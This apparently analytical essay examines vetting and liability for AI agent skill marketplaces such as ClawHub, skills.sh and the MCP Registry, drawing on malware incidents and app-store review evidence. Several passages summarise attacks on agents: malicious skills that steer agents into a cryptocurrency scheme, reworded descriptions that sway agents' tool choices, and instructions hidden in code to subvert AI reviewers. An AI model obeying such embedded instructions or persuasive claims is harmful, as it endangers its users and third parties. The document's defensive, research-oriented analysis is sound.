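Whether buyers can see the vetting also strongly affects the case for liability. In the example with fully aware buyers, the best operator liability is zero if they can see the vetting and about 89 if they can't, almost the same as when buyers were bystanders. Someone who thinks buyers are well informed about harm can still favour liability because buyers know little about vetting.

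Buyers can learn from experience and abandon an operator with a bad record, a possible remedy that the model leaves out. Hua and Spier agree that platforms have a long-run interest in feedback systems that help them keep their users. They also note that sellers manipulate reviews, that fake reviews are bought and sold, and that some users don't leave bad reviews for fear of retaliation.

Operators with free listings can't raise prices, so visible vetting can reward them only through more users, more subscriptions to the agent or a better reputation. Hidden vetting costs them money without bringing any of these benefits.

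### What happened at ClawHub

ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, is a good test of voluntary vetting because its operator began with almost none and later added a lot. In early February 2026, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish there. Snyk (2026) found no security review or code signing.

The security firm Koi then checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub. According to Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026), 341 were malicious, and 335 of those seemed to come from a single campaign. Many posed as cryptocurrency tools or YouTube utilities, and 29 had names similar to ClawHub's. The findings reached the technology press on 3 February in Underhill's *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub* (2026).

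At this stage, only some malicious skills were being removed. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a malicious skill that disappeared from ClawHub on 3 February while a variant stayed up and collected nearly 100 installations. On 5 February, Snyk published a scan of 3,984 skills. Its staff had confirmed 76 as malicious, and eight of those were still available on ClawHub.

According to The Hacker News, OpenClaw first responded by letting signed-in users report suspicious skills. It then announced a partnership with VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, on 7 February (the date given in Penligent's *OpenClaw + VirusTotal*). VirusTotal would scan every new skill and re-scan active ones daily. ClawHub would block anything marked as malicious but leave suspicious skills available with a warning. OpenClaw also hired a security adviser and promised to publish a threat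 model and a security roadmap. It admitted that scanning was "not a silver bullet" and listed "a signal of intent" among the benefits, which is roughly what the marketing theory predicts.

Attacks continued, and by 16 February Koi had found 824 malicious skills, including some that posed as security scanners. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub from February to May and found five harmful skills that the scans had not blocked. Another security firm had publicly reported one of them in March, but buyers could still download it in mid-May. A second skill had passed ClawHub's automated audit even though it used a lure very similar to the one in more than 300 of the February skills.

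OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) covered the findings on 25 June. The cases show that a public warning did not always lead to prompt removal, though they can't be used to estimate how many malicious skills remained.

ClawHub has continued to add checks. On 1 June it announced that NVIDIA would help screen its skills, and buyers can now read the results. The audit page for one listing, ClawHub's *Aistore*, warns that the skill tells the agent to install other tools with too little user control. Later in June a security company reported 23 third-party listings whose names made them look official. According to a machine-written news item, DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*, ClawHub tightened its naming rules on the day of the disclosure and removed the listings within two days,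 though nobody had found malicious code in them.

Other marketplaces still had problems in the autumn. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) found that a test skill that a security firm had used in June to expose weaknesses was still publicly available on 23 September. In late November, Zahn reported in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that skills.sh still listed a malicious copy of a popular coding skill.

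### Vetting after the damage

OpenClaw acted quickly, but only after others had found the problem. It announced VirusTotal scanning four days after the first press reports, and Unit 42 says the public findings prompted the partnership. In its announcement, OpenClaw mentioned "documented cases" of attacks and said it was not waiting for the problem to grow.

This sequence partly supports the voluntary view. A free marketplace added scanning, published the results and kept adding checks, apparently because of bad publicity. It also fits the theory of hidden effort. ClawHub had little to gain by checking more while nobody outside knew how little it checked, but it had a reason to do so once Koi and Snyk exposed the lack of vetting.

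Vetting of this kind starts only when outsiders go looking, after the first users have been harmed. It also depends on buyers punishing a careless operator, and there is little sign that they punished ClawHub. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (Saha, Faghih and Feizi, 2026) reports that the marketplace had 64,000 skills in May, more than twenty times as many as Koi had examined in early February. The new scans may have reassured buyers, or perhaps few had been worried. The number of listings reflects publishers' enthusiasm better than buyers', so it can't settle whether buyers punished ClawHub.

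### Why the counts of malicious skills differ

Buyers trying to judge ClawHub by its record would have found a confusing range of figures. Besides Koi and Snyk, the software company Airia scanned a mixture of skills from ClawHub and GitHub for its *Skills are the new supply chain. The marketplace is not ready* (2026).

| Who counted, and when | Skills examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
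| Koi, early February | 2,857 | Malicious skills | 341 (12%) |
| Snyk, 5 February | 3,984 | Skills that staff confirmed as malicious | 76 (2%) |
| Snyk, 5 February | 3,984 | Skills with a critical security problem | 534 (13%) |
| Snyk, 5 February | 3,984 | Skills with any security problem | 1,467 (37%) |
| Koi, 16 February | Over 10,700 | Malicious skills | 824 (about 8%) |
| Airia, 4 May | 46,316 | Skills with malware or exposed credentials | 4,956 (11%) |

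Much of the difference comes from what people count. A skill in which a developer accidentally left a password is unsafe but not malicious. Airia counts such mistakes together with malware. Snyk separates them in its text, but its headline gives 1,467 "malicious payloads", which is the number of skills with any security problem. Its count of 76 malicious skills is probably too low, because its staff reviewed only hundreds of the 3,984 skills by hand.

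Duplicates also raise the totals. Snyk counts a malicious skill again each time someone republishes it under a new name or account, and it found one user behind more than 40 skills that followed the same pattern. Almost all of Koi's 341 skills seem to come from one campaign, so that total reflects how active one group of attackers was more than how likely an ordinary tool is to be dangerous.

The marketplace also changed from day to day as attackers uploaded skills and ClawHub removed them. Saha and colleagues cite one report of 1,184 malicious skills and others in which up to 47% of ClawHub skills were malicious or had security problems. Most of the companies that publish these numbers sell protection against the threat they measure. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, but the companies have little reason to define the threat narrowly.

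The main difficulty for the voluntary view is that buyers can't use any of these figures to compare operators. To reward good vetting, buyers would need to know how often each marketplace lets a harmful tool through, measured the same way for all of them. Without such a measure, an operator that improved its vetting could still look worse than a rival nobody had investigated.

### What buyers can learn from a listing

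Popularity is the most obvious clue to a tool's quality, but attackers can make a new tool look popular by adding it to a popular collection. In June 2026, AIR built a test skill that was harmless apart from collecting users' email addresses. According to The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, AIR got the skill into a collection with about 36,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, and promoted it with an Instagram advertisement. AIR says the skill reached roughly 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. The stars were for the collection as a whole, so they were not evidence of the new skill's quality. AIR sells a vetted marketplace and so had an interest in this result, but it did test a real skill on a real marketplace.

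Installation counts are no better. The malicious skills that gathered more than 1.7 million installations on skills.sh in the summer were on its trending list by 11 July. Their installation counts were still rising when researchers noticed them on 1 August, according to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*. The number of victims is unknown because the total covers many related skills, and one user may have installed several.

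TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* adds that these skills did nothing harmful until they had been installed many times. Even an accurate installation count would therefore have misled buyers, because it would have counted installations of the harmless versions. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, made things worse by displaying the skills as trending.

Badges and audit results ought to be more useful, because someone has checked something. A badge can show who publishes a tool, but that is little help when the publisher's own releases become dangerous. In May 2026, attackers released a malicious version of Nx Console, an extension for the code editor VS Code that had a verified-publisher badge and about 2.2 million installations. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) reports that the malicious version was available for only about 18 minutes.

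ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that the malicious skill still on skills.sh in November displayed passes from three independent security audits. This is a serious problem for the theory of visible effort. In Hua and Spier's model, buyers can see how likely the operator is to catch a harmful publisher, but a buyer on skills.sh or ClawHub sees only which scans were run and their results. A weak scan can produce the same green mark as a strict one, and an operator that wants to look careful may find the weak one cheaper.

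Defenders of the voluntary view reasonably reply that buyers only have to judge the store, not every tool in it, just as supermarket customers don't have to test the milk. Buyers can learn about a store from news of a disaster, even if they can't from its listings. This argument is strongest for operators with a famous name and a small catalogue, such as Cursor, because one bad plugin would attract a lot of attention. It is weaker for a directory of tens of thousands of skills, whose users may not know who runs it.

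### Agents that choose for their users

Agents increasingly choose tools themselves, and in principle they could choose more carefully than people, because they can read every line of a skill and every audit report without getting bored. If agents reliably preferred well-vetted tools, operators would have a strong reason to provide them.

So far, agents seem easy to sway. Saha and colleagues compared real ClawHub skills with versions they had reworded to be more attractive. The altered skills outranked their originals in search results in up to 86% of cases. When agents had to choose between two skills that did the same job, they picked the one with the altered description 77.6% of the time on average across four models, compared with the 50% expected from an agent with no preference.

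Some of the successful descriptions simply claimed that the skill was trustworthy or well maintained. If such claims attract customers without evidence, publishers have less reason to make them true, and operators gain less of an advantage from expensive vetting.

These experiments do not show how agents would choose between marketplaces, because both skills in each pair came from the same catalogue. The four models tested, which included GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-mini, are also weaker than the best ones available now, and newer models may be more sceptical. An operator could reduce the problem by ranking tools on its own test results instead of the publisher's description. But it would need a reason to do so, and users are unlikely to complain about search results they never see.

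### Harm that buyers leave out of account

Some harmful tools do little or no damage that their buyers would notice. Of the five skills that Unit 42 found, one gave financial advice and steered people towards products that earned its publisher a commission. A user could take poor advice from it for months without suspecting the skill, and so would have no reason to leave ClawHub.

Another of the five drew agents into a cryptocurrency scheme. The agents pooled money to launch a token, and the publisher could sell tokens it had bought cheaply to outside investors who mistook the activity for real demand. These investors had not installed anything and had probably never heard of ClawHub. The people who did install it might even have hoped to profit from the launch, so their caution would have done little to protect anyone else.

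Stolen credentials spread the harm further. GitHub's head of security said the malicious Nx Console release led to a break-in in which thieves copied about 3,800 of the company's internal code repositories. Hartman also lists OpenAI, Grafana Labs and Mistral AI as downstream victims. In the fake coding skills campaign, attackers used a stolen access token to plant malware in 20 repositories belonging to an uninvolved developer. Anyone who used that developer's code was at risk, even if they had never installed a skill.

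In Hua and Spier's terms, all these cases reduce δ. Suppose that 60% of the harm from malicious tools falls on people other than the buyers, and that buyers notice three quarters of the rest. Then δ is 0.3, and the operator in the example does no vetting even if buyers can see exactly how much vetting it does. These percentages are made up, and nobody has measured δ for agent tools, but the calculation shows that buyers can be fairly careful about their own safety and still give the operator no reason to vet.

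Companies are probably the buyers with the highest δ. If a tool exposes customer records, the company may face claims, lose business and have to pay for the clean-up, so it bears part of a harm that an individual user could ignore. A company is also more likely to have staff who can question an operator about its methods and test a sample of its tools. Voluntary vetting is therefore most plausible in marketplaces that earn their money from companies, and least plausible in free directories where individuals or their agents install whatever is listed first.

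## The view that registries should stay open and others should do the checking

The maintainers of the official MCP Registry chose to leave code checking to others. Supporters of open registries agree that tools need checking, but think people closer to the buyer than the registry operator should do it.

### What the MCP Registry checks

Model Context Protocol (2025), the project behind the MCP standard, opened the registry as a preview in September 2025 after work by people from at least nine companies. The registry holds a short record for each server, with its name, a description, where to find it and how to start it. The code is usually stored on a *package registry*, a service such as npm or PyPI where developers download software. If the server runs on the publisher's computers, the record gives a web address instead.

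Before listing a server, the registry checks that the publisher controls the name on the record. According to Model Context Protocol, only the owner of a GitHub account or web domain can publish under its name. This stops a stranger from posing as a bank, but a thief can still publish under a newly registered account. Even this narrow check needs maintenance. PolicyLayer's *MCP Registry OIDC Token Replay* describes a flaw, since fixed, that could have let the operator of a rogue registry publish elsewhere under a publisher's name.

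Under Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, the maintainers remove illegal content, spam, servers that don't work, and malware, including malware uploaded for research. They leave up buggy servers, servers that duplicate others, adult content, and servers with security vulnerabilities. A server with a mistake that lets attackers read a customer database can therefore stay listed, as long as its author didn't intend the harm.

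Anyone who finds a malicious server should report it to the package registry first and then to the MCP Registry's maintainers. When the maintainers remove a server, they mark its record as deleted but normally leave the record readable. The operators of each catalogue that copied the record decide whether to remove their copy. The maintainers tell users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". Model Context Protocol's *Terms of Service* (2025) disclaims responsibility for every listed server and advises users to evaluate each one themselves.

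The registry's maintainers leave code scanning to the package registries that host the code and to the catalogues that copy the list. They want agent developers to use a catalogue built on top of the registry, such as the one GitHub runs, rather than connect agents to the registry directly. The decision not to scan code was a matter of timing as well as principle. According to *MCP Community Begins Work on Official MCP Metaregistry* (Gooding, 2025), the founders put off scanning until after the first version but did not rule it out. More than a year after launch, the registry is still a preview and leaves scanning to others.

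### The case for an open list

An open registry lets a developer who has written a server for an obscure database publish it without waiting for approval. Reviewers are poor judges of which niche tools will turn out to matter, and wrongly rejecting a good server does more harm at the official registry than at a single catalogue, because every catalogue that relies on the registry loses the server. If only one catalogue rejects it, the others can still carry it.

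A central reviewer would also have a lot to read. In April 2026, the group that runs the Model Context Protocol (MCP) registry had four listed active members and one half-hour meeting a week. PolicyLayer, a company that sells controls for agents, keeps risk records on 32,000 MCP servers. Reviewing that many once, at five minutes each, would take about 2,700 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work for one person, and every update would need another review. Language models can now do much of the reading, so this is less of a bottleneck than it would have been a few years ago, but someone still has to pay for the models and respond to publishers who dispute the results.

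Buyers also differ in how much risk they will accept. A student trying out a server on a spare laptop can tolerate bugs that would be unacceptable in a hospital. A standard strict enough for the hospital would deprive the student of most of the catalogue, and a looser one would be useless to the hospital. The Model Context Protocol project therefore expects public catalogues to serve different tastes, and companies with strict requirements to keep private ones.

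These are good arguments for tolerating mediocre or slightly risky tools. They are much weaker when applied to malware, which neither the student nor the hospital wants and which the registry already bans. The disagreement about malware is over who should pay to look for it.

### Models in which operator liability backfires

Supporters of open registries can also point to economic models in which holding operators liable does more harm than good. *Platform Liability and Innovation* (Jeon, Lefouili and Madio, 2026) models a marketplace where some sellers invent products and others copy them, sometimes illegally. The law requires the operator to screen for illegal copies and remove those it finds. An inventor then faces less competition and earns more from each buyer, but some buyers leave the marketplace because they liked the cheap copies.

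As a hypothetical example, suppose an inventor earns 10 from each of 1,000 buyers, and removing the copies raises this to 12. If 100 buyers leave, the inventor earns 10,800 instead of 10,000, and inventing becomes more attractive. If 250 leave, the inventor earns 9,000, so some would-be inventors don't enter the market. When liability reduces innovation in this way, the buyers, inventors, copiers and operator in the model are all worse off.

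The result depends on the copies being harmless. Jeon and colleagues assume that buyers know when they are buying a copy and suffer no direct harm from it, and that all trade takes place on one platform. By contrast, removing a skill that steals passwords makes the marketplace more attractive to buyers and so helps honest publishers. The model applies better to an operator that fears lawsuits so much that it also removes useful unofficial tools. Hua and Spier draw a similar distinction, noting that the victims in that model are rights holders who compete with the copiers.

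Yasui (2022), in *欠陥商品に対するプラットフォームの損害賠償責任に関する経済学的分析*, models the sale of defective goods on a platform. In the model, a seller takes care because buyers avoid products with a bad reputation. If the platform promises compensation, buyers have less reason to care about the seller's reputation, so the seller can spend less on safety and keep its customers.

In the earlier numerical example, a harmful tool causes 48 more in expected harm than a safe one. If buyers bore all the harm and could tell the two apart by reputation, they would pay 48 less for the harmful tool. If the operator compensates buyers for 60 of every 100 in harm, the difference shrinks to about 19. With full compensation, the difference disappears and the market no longer rewards being careful.

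Yasui's argument depends on sellers who can choose how careful to be and a platform that cannot exclude unsafe products in advance. It also depends on reputations that inform buyers and give sellers a reason to be careful. A publisher with a throwaway account has no reputation to protect, and installation counts on skills.sh did not warn buyers about malicious skills. Compensation could still make an established software company less careful with its MCP server, because the company has a reputation to lose.

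In *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?* (Zennyo, 2023), a platform and its sellers share the cost of compensating consumers. When the platform pays more of that cost, the sellers pay less and so spend less on safety. A platform that can choose how to divide the cost therefore takes on none of it. If the law forces it to take a share, consumers may gain or lose. They are more likely to gain if the platform faces competition, and less likely if it also sells its own goods.

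Zennyo finds that platform liability is less likely to help consumers when sellers can't pay damages. But if the platform can invest in screening out such sellers, liability encourages it to do so, which increases the benefit to society. Zennyo also finds that a rule covering only established platforms may deter new ones from entering, which is a reason to doubt that exempting small marketplaces would protect them.

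Hua and Spier acknowledge that liability often makes products less safe in Yasui's and Zennyo's frameworks. In their own, liability makes products safer because the operator responds by blocking harmful publishers or pricing them out. Much of the disagreement comes from what the models assume about publishers. In Hua and Spier's main model, a publisher is harmful or safe from the start, so liability can't make publishers less careful. That assumption fits a thief well, but a developer who might or might not test a script before uploading it is closer to the sellers in the other two models.

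Hua and Spier also want operator liability to supplement the publisher's liability rather than replace it. If publishers must still pay for the harm they can afford to cover, and the operator pays only for the rest, publishers keep their reason to be careful. This largely answers Zennyo's concern but not Yasui's, because buyers who expect compensation will give less attention to reputation no matter who provides the money.

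### A registry with no income

These models all describe businesses that earn money from the trade they host. Hua and Spier assume that the platform never makes a loss, so they don't consider a registry that charges nothing and has no other income. The calculation below, which is not theirs, applies the earlier invented numbers to an operator that minimizes its own costs. All amounts after the second column are per prospective publisher.

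| Operator liability (wp) | Audit effort (e) | Damages for harmful tools it missed | Damages for safe tools that went wrong | Cost of auditing | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 1.05 |
| 60 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.08 | 0.64 | 2.47 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.80 | 0.96 | 3.59 |

A liability of 60 brings auditing to the socially best level, as before, but the registry loses about 2.5 for every publisher who wants to join. More auditing would not eliminate this loss, because the largest part of it is damages for safe tools that occasionally go wrong. Any liability above zero produces some loss, so a registry like this would have to close, start charging or find a sponsor.

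The worst outcome would be for the registry to close. In this example, the total value to everyone, net of losses, is 10.3 per prospective publisher for a well-vetted registry, 8.7 for a completely unvetted one, and zero for a closed one. A law meant to gain the extra 1.6 could therefore lose the 8.7 by causing the registry to close, unless the publishers moved to another marketplace that could afford the liability.

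In the example, the registry could cover its loss by charging publishers about 2.7, and safe publishers could afford up to 15. The registry would then audit very slightly less, at 0.73, because it would lose a little money whenever it blocked a publisher. However, the 15 includes everything a publisher gains from a listing, and publishers who give their tools away may gain satisfaction but no money.

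A sponsor is more realistic for the MCP Registry, whose contributors include Anthropic, GitHub and Microsoft. These companies could afford both the auditing and the damages, though they might prefer to stop contributing. Lawmakers could also exempt the registry, which only lists tools, and make the commercial catalogues that copy it liable. Those catalogues are more likely to have an income, and they, rather than the registry, present the tools to buyers.

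### Curated catalogues and company lists

Docker (2025) describes a catalogue that does checks the official registry doesn't. Docker, which makes software for running programs in sealed containers, ties each server it builds for its MCP catalogue to one exact version of the code. Every night its system looks for newer versions and proposes updates. Two AI agents, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, then read the changes. A critical finding blocks the update, while less serious ones produce a warning. At the time of the announcement, staff were still reading the agents' reports, but Docker planned to approve most updates automatically later.

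Attackers can target an AI reviewer by hiding instructions to it in the code it reads. Docker therefore runs its reviewers without internet access or passwords and doesn't let them alter the code. By December 2025 the reviewers had found programming errors with security consequences, but nothing malicious. Docker's catalogue may attract few attackers, or the reviewers may have missed some malicious code. Docker gave no error rates that would show which.

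Catalogues run by companies can also disappear when the company's plans change. In December 2025 Google Cloud previewed a service that let customers list, enable and disable MCP servers. According to its *Cloud API Registry release notes*, the company announced the end of that function in April 2026 and shut it down on 30 July, giving customers who relied on it three months to find a replacement.

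A company can also keep an *allowlist*, a list of the only tools its staff may install. Its security team knows which systems hold sensitive data, so it can judge a tool's risk to the company better than any central reviewer could. But companies end up repeating each other's work. If 500 companies each spend ten hours checking the same popular server, they use 5,000 hours on something one good reviewer might have done in fifty. Individuals have no security team, so allowlists do little for the people who most need help.

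### Certifiers and who pays them

An independent certifier could avoid most of this repetition by checking a tool once and giving the result to everyone. PolicyLayer already does something like this. It checks npm for new versions every ten minutes, records which functions each server offers and what they can reach, and grades the server.

Certifiers, however, have their own incentives. Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin (2025), in *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard*, study for-profit institutions that publish reputations. In their model, sellers can deliver the goods or keep the buyer's money and deliver nothing, and a platform gives each seller a label that is sometimes wrong. Buyers rely on the labels, and sellers adopt whichever behavior earns them more. Inaccurate labels therefore mislead buyers and reduce the reward for honesty.

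Certifiers are most tempted to lower their standards when publishers pay them, because a certifier that refuses too many badges will lose business to a more lenient one. Buyers would prefer the strict certifier, but they aren't its customers and often can't tell the two apart. The malicious skill on skills.sh had passed three audits, although nobody has shown that its publisher paid for them.

*Raising the Bar* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2023) used data from hundreds of product categories to study what happened after eBay made its certification of sellers more selective. The data supported the paper's model, in which a stricter threshold changes the distribution of both quality and prices. A certifier that lowers its standard to win customers could therefore affect the whole market, not just the few sellers who barely qualify. But eBay set this standard for its own marketplace, so the study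 doesn't show what happens when certifiers compete for fees from the people they certify.

Certifiers would have a better reason to be strict if their fees came from buyers, or from insurers who would have to cover the losses. If publishers have to pay, a marketplace could pool their fees and assign certifiers at random, so that publishers couldn't shop around for a lenient one.

### Limiting what a tool can do

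Limits on a tool's access can protect a buyer even when nobody has vetted the tool. Docker runs servers in containers, which make it harder for a malicious server to reach the rest of the computer. PolicyLayer supplies rules that a company can load into a *gateway*, a program that sits between the agent and its tools and blocks forbidden requests.

Limits also reduce the amount of vetting worth paying for. If they cut the harm in the example from 100 to 60, the best audit effort falls from 0.75 to 0.5, and the cost of auditing falls by about 70%. An agent developer can impose such limits on every tool at once, whichever marketplace it came from.

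But a tool needs some access to be useful, and a malicious tool can abuse whatever access it is given. Docker cites a fake package called postmark-mcp, in which a single line of code secretly copied outgoing emails to an attacker. A container would not have stopped this, because an email tool must be able to send email. A rule restricting who could receive the messages might have worked, but someone would have had to write and maintain it, and users tend to switch off rules that get in their way.

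### When each layer relies on another

The main objection to the open view is that everyone may assume someone else has done the checking. The MCP Registry's maintainers rely on npm and the catalogues. A catalogue's developers may assume that tools in an official registry are safe, and a buyer may assume the same of tools in a familiar app.

Some developers have found this problem in their own software. portel-dev's *REGISTRY SECURITY ANALYSIS* acknowledges that portel-dev's program displayed a star next to every server from the registry, with no warning about unverified sources. The first of the two outside checks can also be missing, because a server that runs on its publisher's computers may have no package for npm to scan.

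Several weak checks can add up to a strong one, but only if each party keeps making an effort. Three independent checks that each catch half of all harmful tools let through one in eight. If each party relaxes because of the other two and catches only a fifth, about half get through, which is no better than a single check that catches half. Three catalogues that all use the same scanner are also no better than one, because they all miss the same tools.

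The registry's defenders can reply that its maintainers state plainly what they don't check, so anyone who builds a catalogue on the list has had fair warning. That is a reasonable answer for developers, but it doesn't help a buyer who sees only the star.

A more practical reply is to attach the results of each check to the exact code that was examined. Docker's method allows this, because each version's identifier changes if anyone alters the code. The operator of a second catalogue could see who had checked that version and what they had found, and then work on something else. This would not help with servers that run on publishers' own computers, or with skills that fetch their instructions from elsewhere.

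The law could also make one party responsible, most naturally the last company to offer the tool to the buyer. That company could not blame the registry, and the registry could stay open. But there may not always be such a company. In March 2025, Gooding reports, Anthropic's Mahesh Murag described agents that would search the registry mid-task, find a server they had never used and install it themselves. If agents do this without going through a catalogue, the agent's developer is the only company between the publisher and the user.

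## What review has achieved in app stores and browser-extension stores

An agent developer in that position would resemble Apple, which makes the iPhone and checks almost every app that people put on it. Google also checks Android apps in Google Play and browser extensions, small programs that add features to a web browser, in the Chrome Web Store. These stores show what happens when a rich company vets other people's software for years. Some of the evidence comes from the companies, which choose what to publish. The rest, from a court case and university researchers, is less favorable to the companies.

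### What Apple reports

Apple reviewed 9,100,620 submissions in 2025 and rejected 2,093,244 of them, or 23%, according to its *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. Submissions include updates, and a publisher may submit the same app several times before Apple accepts it, so these figures don't count individual apps.

Most rejections had little to do with malware. The table shows which sections of its rules Apple cited when rejecting submissions. The shares add up to more than 100% because one submission can break several rules.

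| Section of the rules | Rejections citing it | Share of rejections | Example of what it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 1,354,418 | 65% | Showing another phone system's icons in the listing |
| Legal | 495,673 | 24% | Collecting personal data without consent |
| Design | 415,532 | 20% | Copycat apps and spam |
| Business | 283,820 | 14% | Avoiding Apple's payment system |
| Safety | 151,159 | 7% | Pornography; weak data security |

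Apple's rejection figures don't list malware separately. A separate announcement, *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026), reports that Apple rejected more than 22,000 submissions for hidden or undocumented features. That is probably the closest figure to a count of deliberate concealment, and it is about 1% of all rejections.

Apple later approved 387,087 submissions that it had first rejected. Some publishers presumably fixed a fault and others persuaded Apple that it had made a mistake, but Apple doesn't report the two groups separately, so outsiders can't calculate its false-positive rate.

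Apple also removed 166,899 apps that were already in the store, 90,608 of them for fraud and 72,271 in a clean-up of outdated apps. Nearly 59,000 apps had passed review as something harmless, such as a puzzle or a calculator, and were then changed to commit financial fraud. If Apple counts all of these as fraud, they make up about two thirds of its fraud removals. Apple keeps watching apps after it lists them, but tens of thousands of apps later used for fraud still passed one of the strictest reviews in the industry. Apple doesn't report how long these apps stayed up or how much money users lost.

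Few publishers who appeal to Apple win. Apple restored 423 apps after 26,305 appeals, or 1.6%, and reinstated 499 developer accounts after 10,127 appeals. Apple says most of the publishers who appealed had lost their apps or accounts for fraud or other illegal activity. That may well be true, but Apple is reviewing its own decisions, so the low reversal rate is weak evidence that it makes few mistakes.

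### What came out in Epic v. Apple

Epic Games sued Apple in 2020 over its control of iPhone apps, and the trial made parts of Apple's review process public. MacRumors' *Apple Rejected Approximately 35% of Apps Submitted to App Store* (2021) reports that 500 people reviewed about 100,000 submissions a week, after automated tools had checked for malware and rule violations. If each person worked 40 hours a week, they spent an average of at most 12 minutes on each submission.

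Review times vary widely around this average. Apple's head of review, Trystan Kosmynka, testified that the last app he had reviewed took five minutes, according to iMore's *Apple says less than 1% of app rejections appealed by developers*. AppleInsider's *First look at App Store human review station on display* quotes him as saying of updates that "some take hours, some up to a minute". Submissions had risen to about 175,000 a week by 2025, which would leave the same 500 people less than seven minutes per submission. Apple says machine learning now helps its reviewers spot malicious patterns and suspicious changes in updates.

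The two sides disagreed about what human reviewers contribute. Epic's security expert, James Mickens, argued that an iPhone's safety is "largely guaranteed by iOS, not the app review process", as Courthouse News reported. iOS, the iPhone's operating system, runs each app in a sandbox and asks the user before giving an app access to things like photos or the camera.

The judge accepted only part of this. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Rule 52 Order After Trial on the Merits* (2021) points out that a sandbox offers little protection when the user has been tricked into granting access. A fake dating app can plausibly ask for someone's photos, then encrypt them and demand a ransom. A reviewer can check whether an app is what its listing claims, and can ask why a tic-tac-toe game needs the camera. The court found these checks simple but thought only people could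 do them. Both Apple and Google now use AI for part of this work.

The court also accepted that review was imperfect. Apple had only a limited ability to stop what the judge called "Jekyll and Hyde" apps, which change their behaviour after approval. A former head of review put the overall error rate at about 15% in 2015, and the court considered this relatively small. The court gave no breakdown, so the figure could include bad apps that Apple approved, good apps that it rejected, or both.

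In Epic's lawsuit against Apple, neither side could show how much harm review prevented. Epic produced examples of scams in the App Store, but the court noted that Epic had not compared them with what would have happened without review. Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, testified that Macs, which can run software from outside Apple's store, have more malware than iPhones. He conceded that Apple had tools for collecting malware data on Macs but not on iPhones, and the judge gave his comparison little weight.

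The trial gave clearer evidence of why Apple reviews apps. In Apple's own surveys, 50% to 62% of iPhone users in most countries said security and privacy were an important part of their decision to buy an iPhone. The court found that people download apps more freely when they trust the store, which particularly helps small, little-known developers. This supports the view that operators will vet voluntarily, at least when they also sell an expensive product that depends on the store's reputation.

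### Why a count of rejections does not measure harm prevented

Google says it kept 1.75 million apps that broke its rules out of Google Play in 2025, down from 2.36 million in 2024, and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts. It runs over 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes and repeats checks afterwards. According to Engadget's *Google Play used AI to help block 1.75 million bad apps*, the company attributes the fall in blocked apps to defences that discourage attackers from trying.

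Google may be right, but the count would also have fallen if its checks had started to miss more or attackers had gone elsewhere. Google's scanner for Android phones found more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google Play in the same year. Apple presents its millions of rejections as evidence of vigilance. If high and low counts can both be signs of success, we can't use the count to judge whether review is working.

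The number of rejected apps doesn't measure how much harm review prevented. It counts an app that crashes the same as one that empties bank accounts, and it counts the same malicious app ten times if a thief submits it ten times and is rejected each time. Estimating the harm prevented by a rejection would require knowing how many people would have installed the app, what it would have done to them, and whether the attacker found another way in.

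*Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* (Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues, 2015), a paper by Google researchers, describes WebEval, the system Google built to find malicious extensions in the Chrome Web Store. Over three years, Google detected 9,523 malicious extensions, nearly a tenth of all those submitted. WebEval had a detection rate of 96.5%, and Google removed half of the malware within 25 minutes of its creation.

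Yet fewer than 100 extensions that escaped immediate detection reached more than 50 million users, an average of at least half a million each. There was about one such extension for every hundred that Google detected. The system was excellent by the share of extensions caught but much worse by the number of people exposed, because the harm was concentrated in a few failures. The 96.5% detection rate is also limited because it can only include malware that somebody eventually found.

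### What outsiders found in the Chrome Web Store

Outside researchers can study the Chrome Web Store because Google reveals why it removed an extension and others keep copies of what it removed. *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) compares 10,426 extensions that Google had removed for malware with 226,762 that had no known problem, using an archive that had recorded the store daily since July 2020. For *Did I Vet You Before?*, Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador (2024) collected the store's contents every day for four years, which gave them 366,617 extensions.

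Both teams found that malware stayed in the store for a long time:

| Who measured | Which extensions | How long they lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Jagpal and colleagues (Google) | Malware that Google detected over three years | Half removed within 25 minutes of creation |
| Hsu and colleagues | Malware removed between 2020 and 2023 | 380 days on average after the last update |
| Moreno and colleagues | Malware removed by March 2024 | Median of 282 days after the harmful version appeared |
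| Moreno and colleagues | All suspected rule-breakers, including those still listed | Median of 581 days |

The figures of 25 minutes and 282 days conflict less than they appear to. The studies are about nine years apart, and Google could count malware that it stopped almost at once, whereas outsiders who check the store once a day mostly see the malware that got through. Outsiders also rely on Google's labels to know what was malicious, so both figures omit harm that Google never noticed.

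User ratings gave almost no warning of malicious extensions. Hsu and colleagues found that about half of these extensions had no ratings, and the rest had a median score of 4.997 out of 5, compared with 5 for harmless extensions. Fake reviews might explain some of the high scores, but the researchers doubt that they were common, since so many of the extensions had no reviews. Users probably didn't know the extensions were malicious. The malicious extensions had about 280 million users in total, counting a person once for each extension they had installed.

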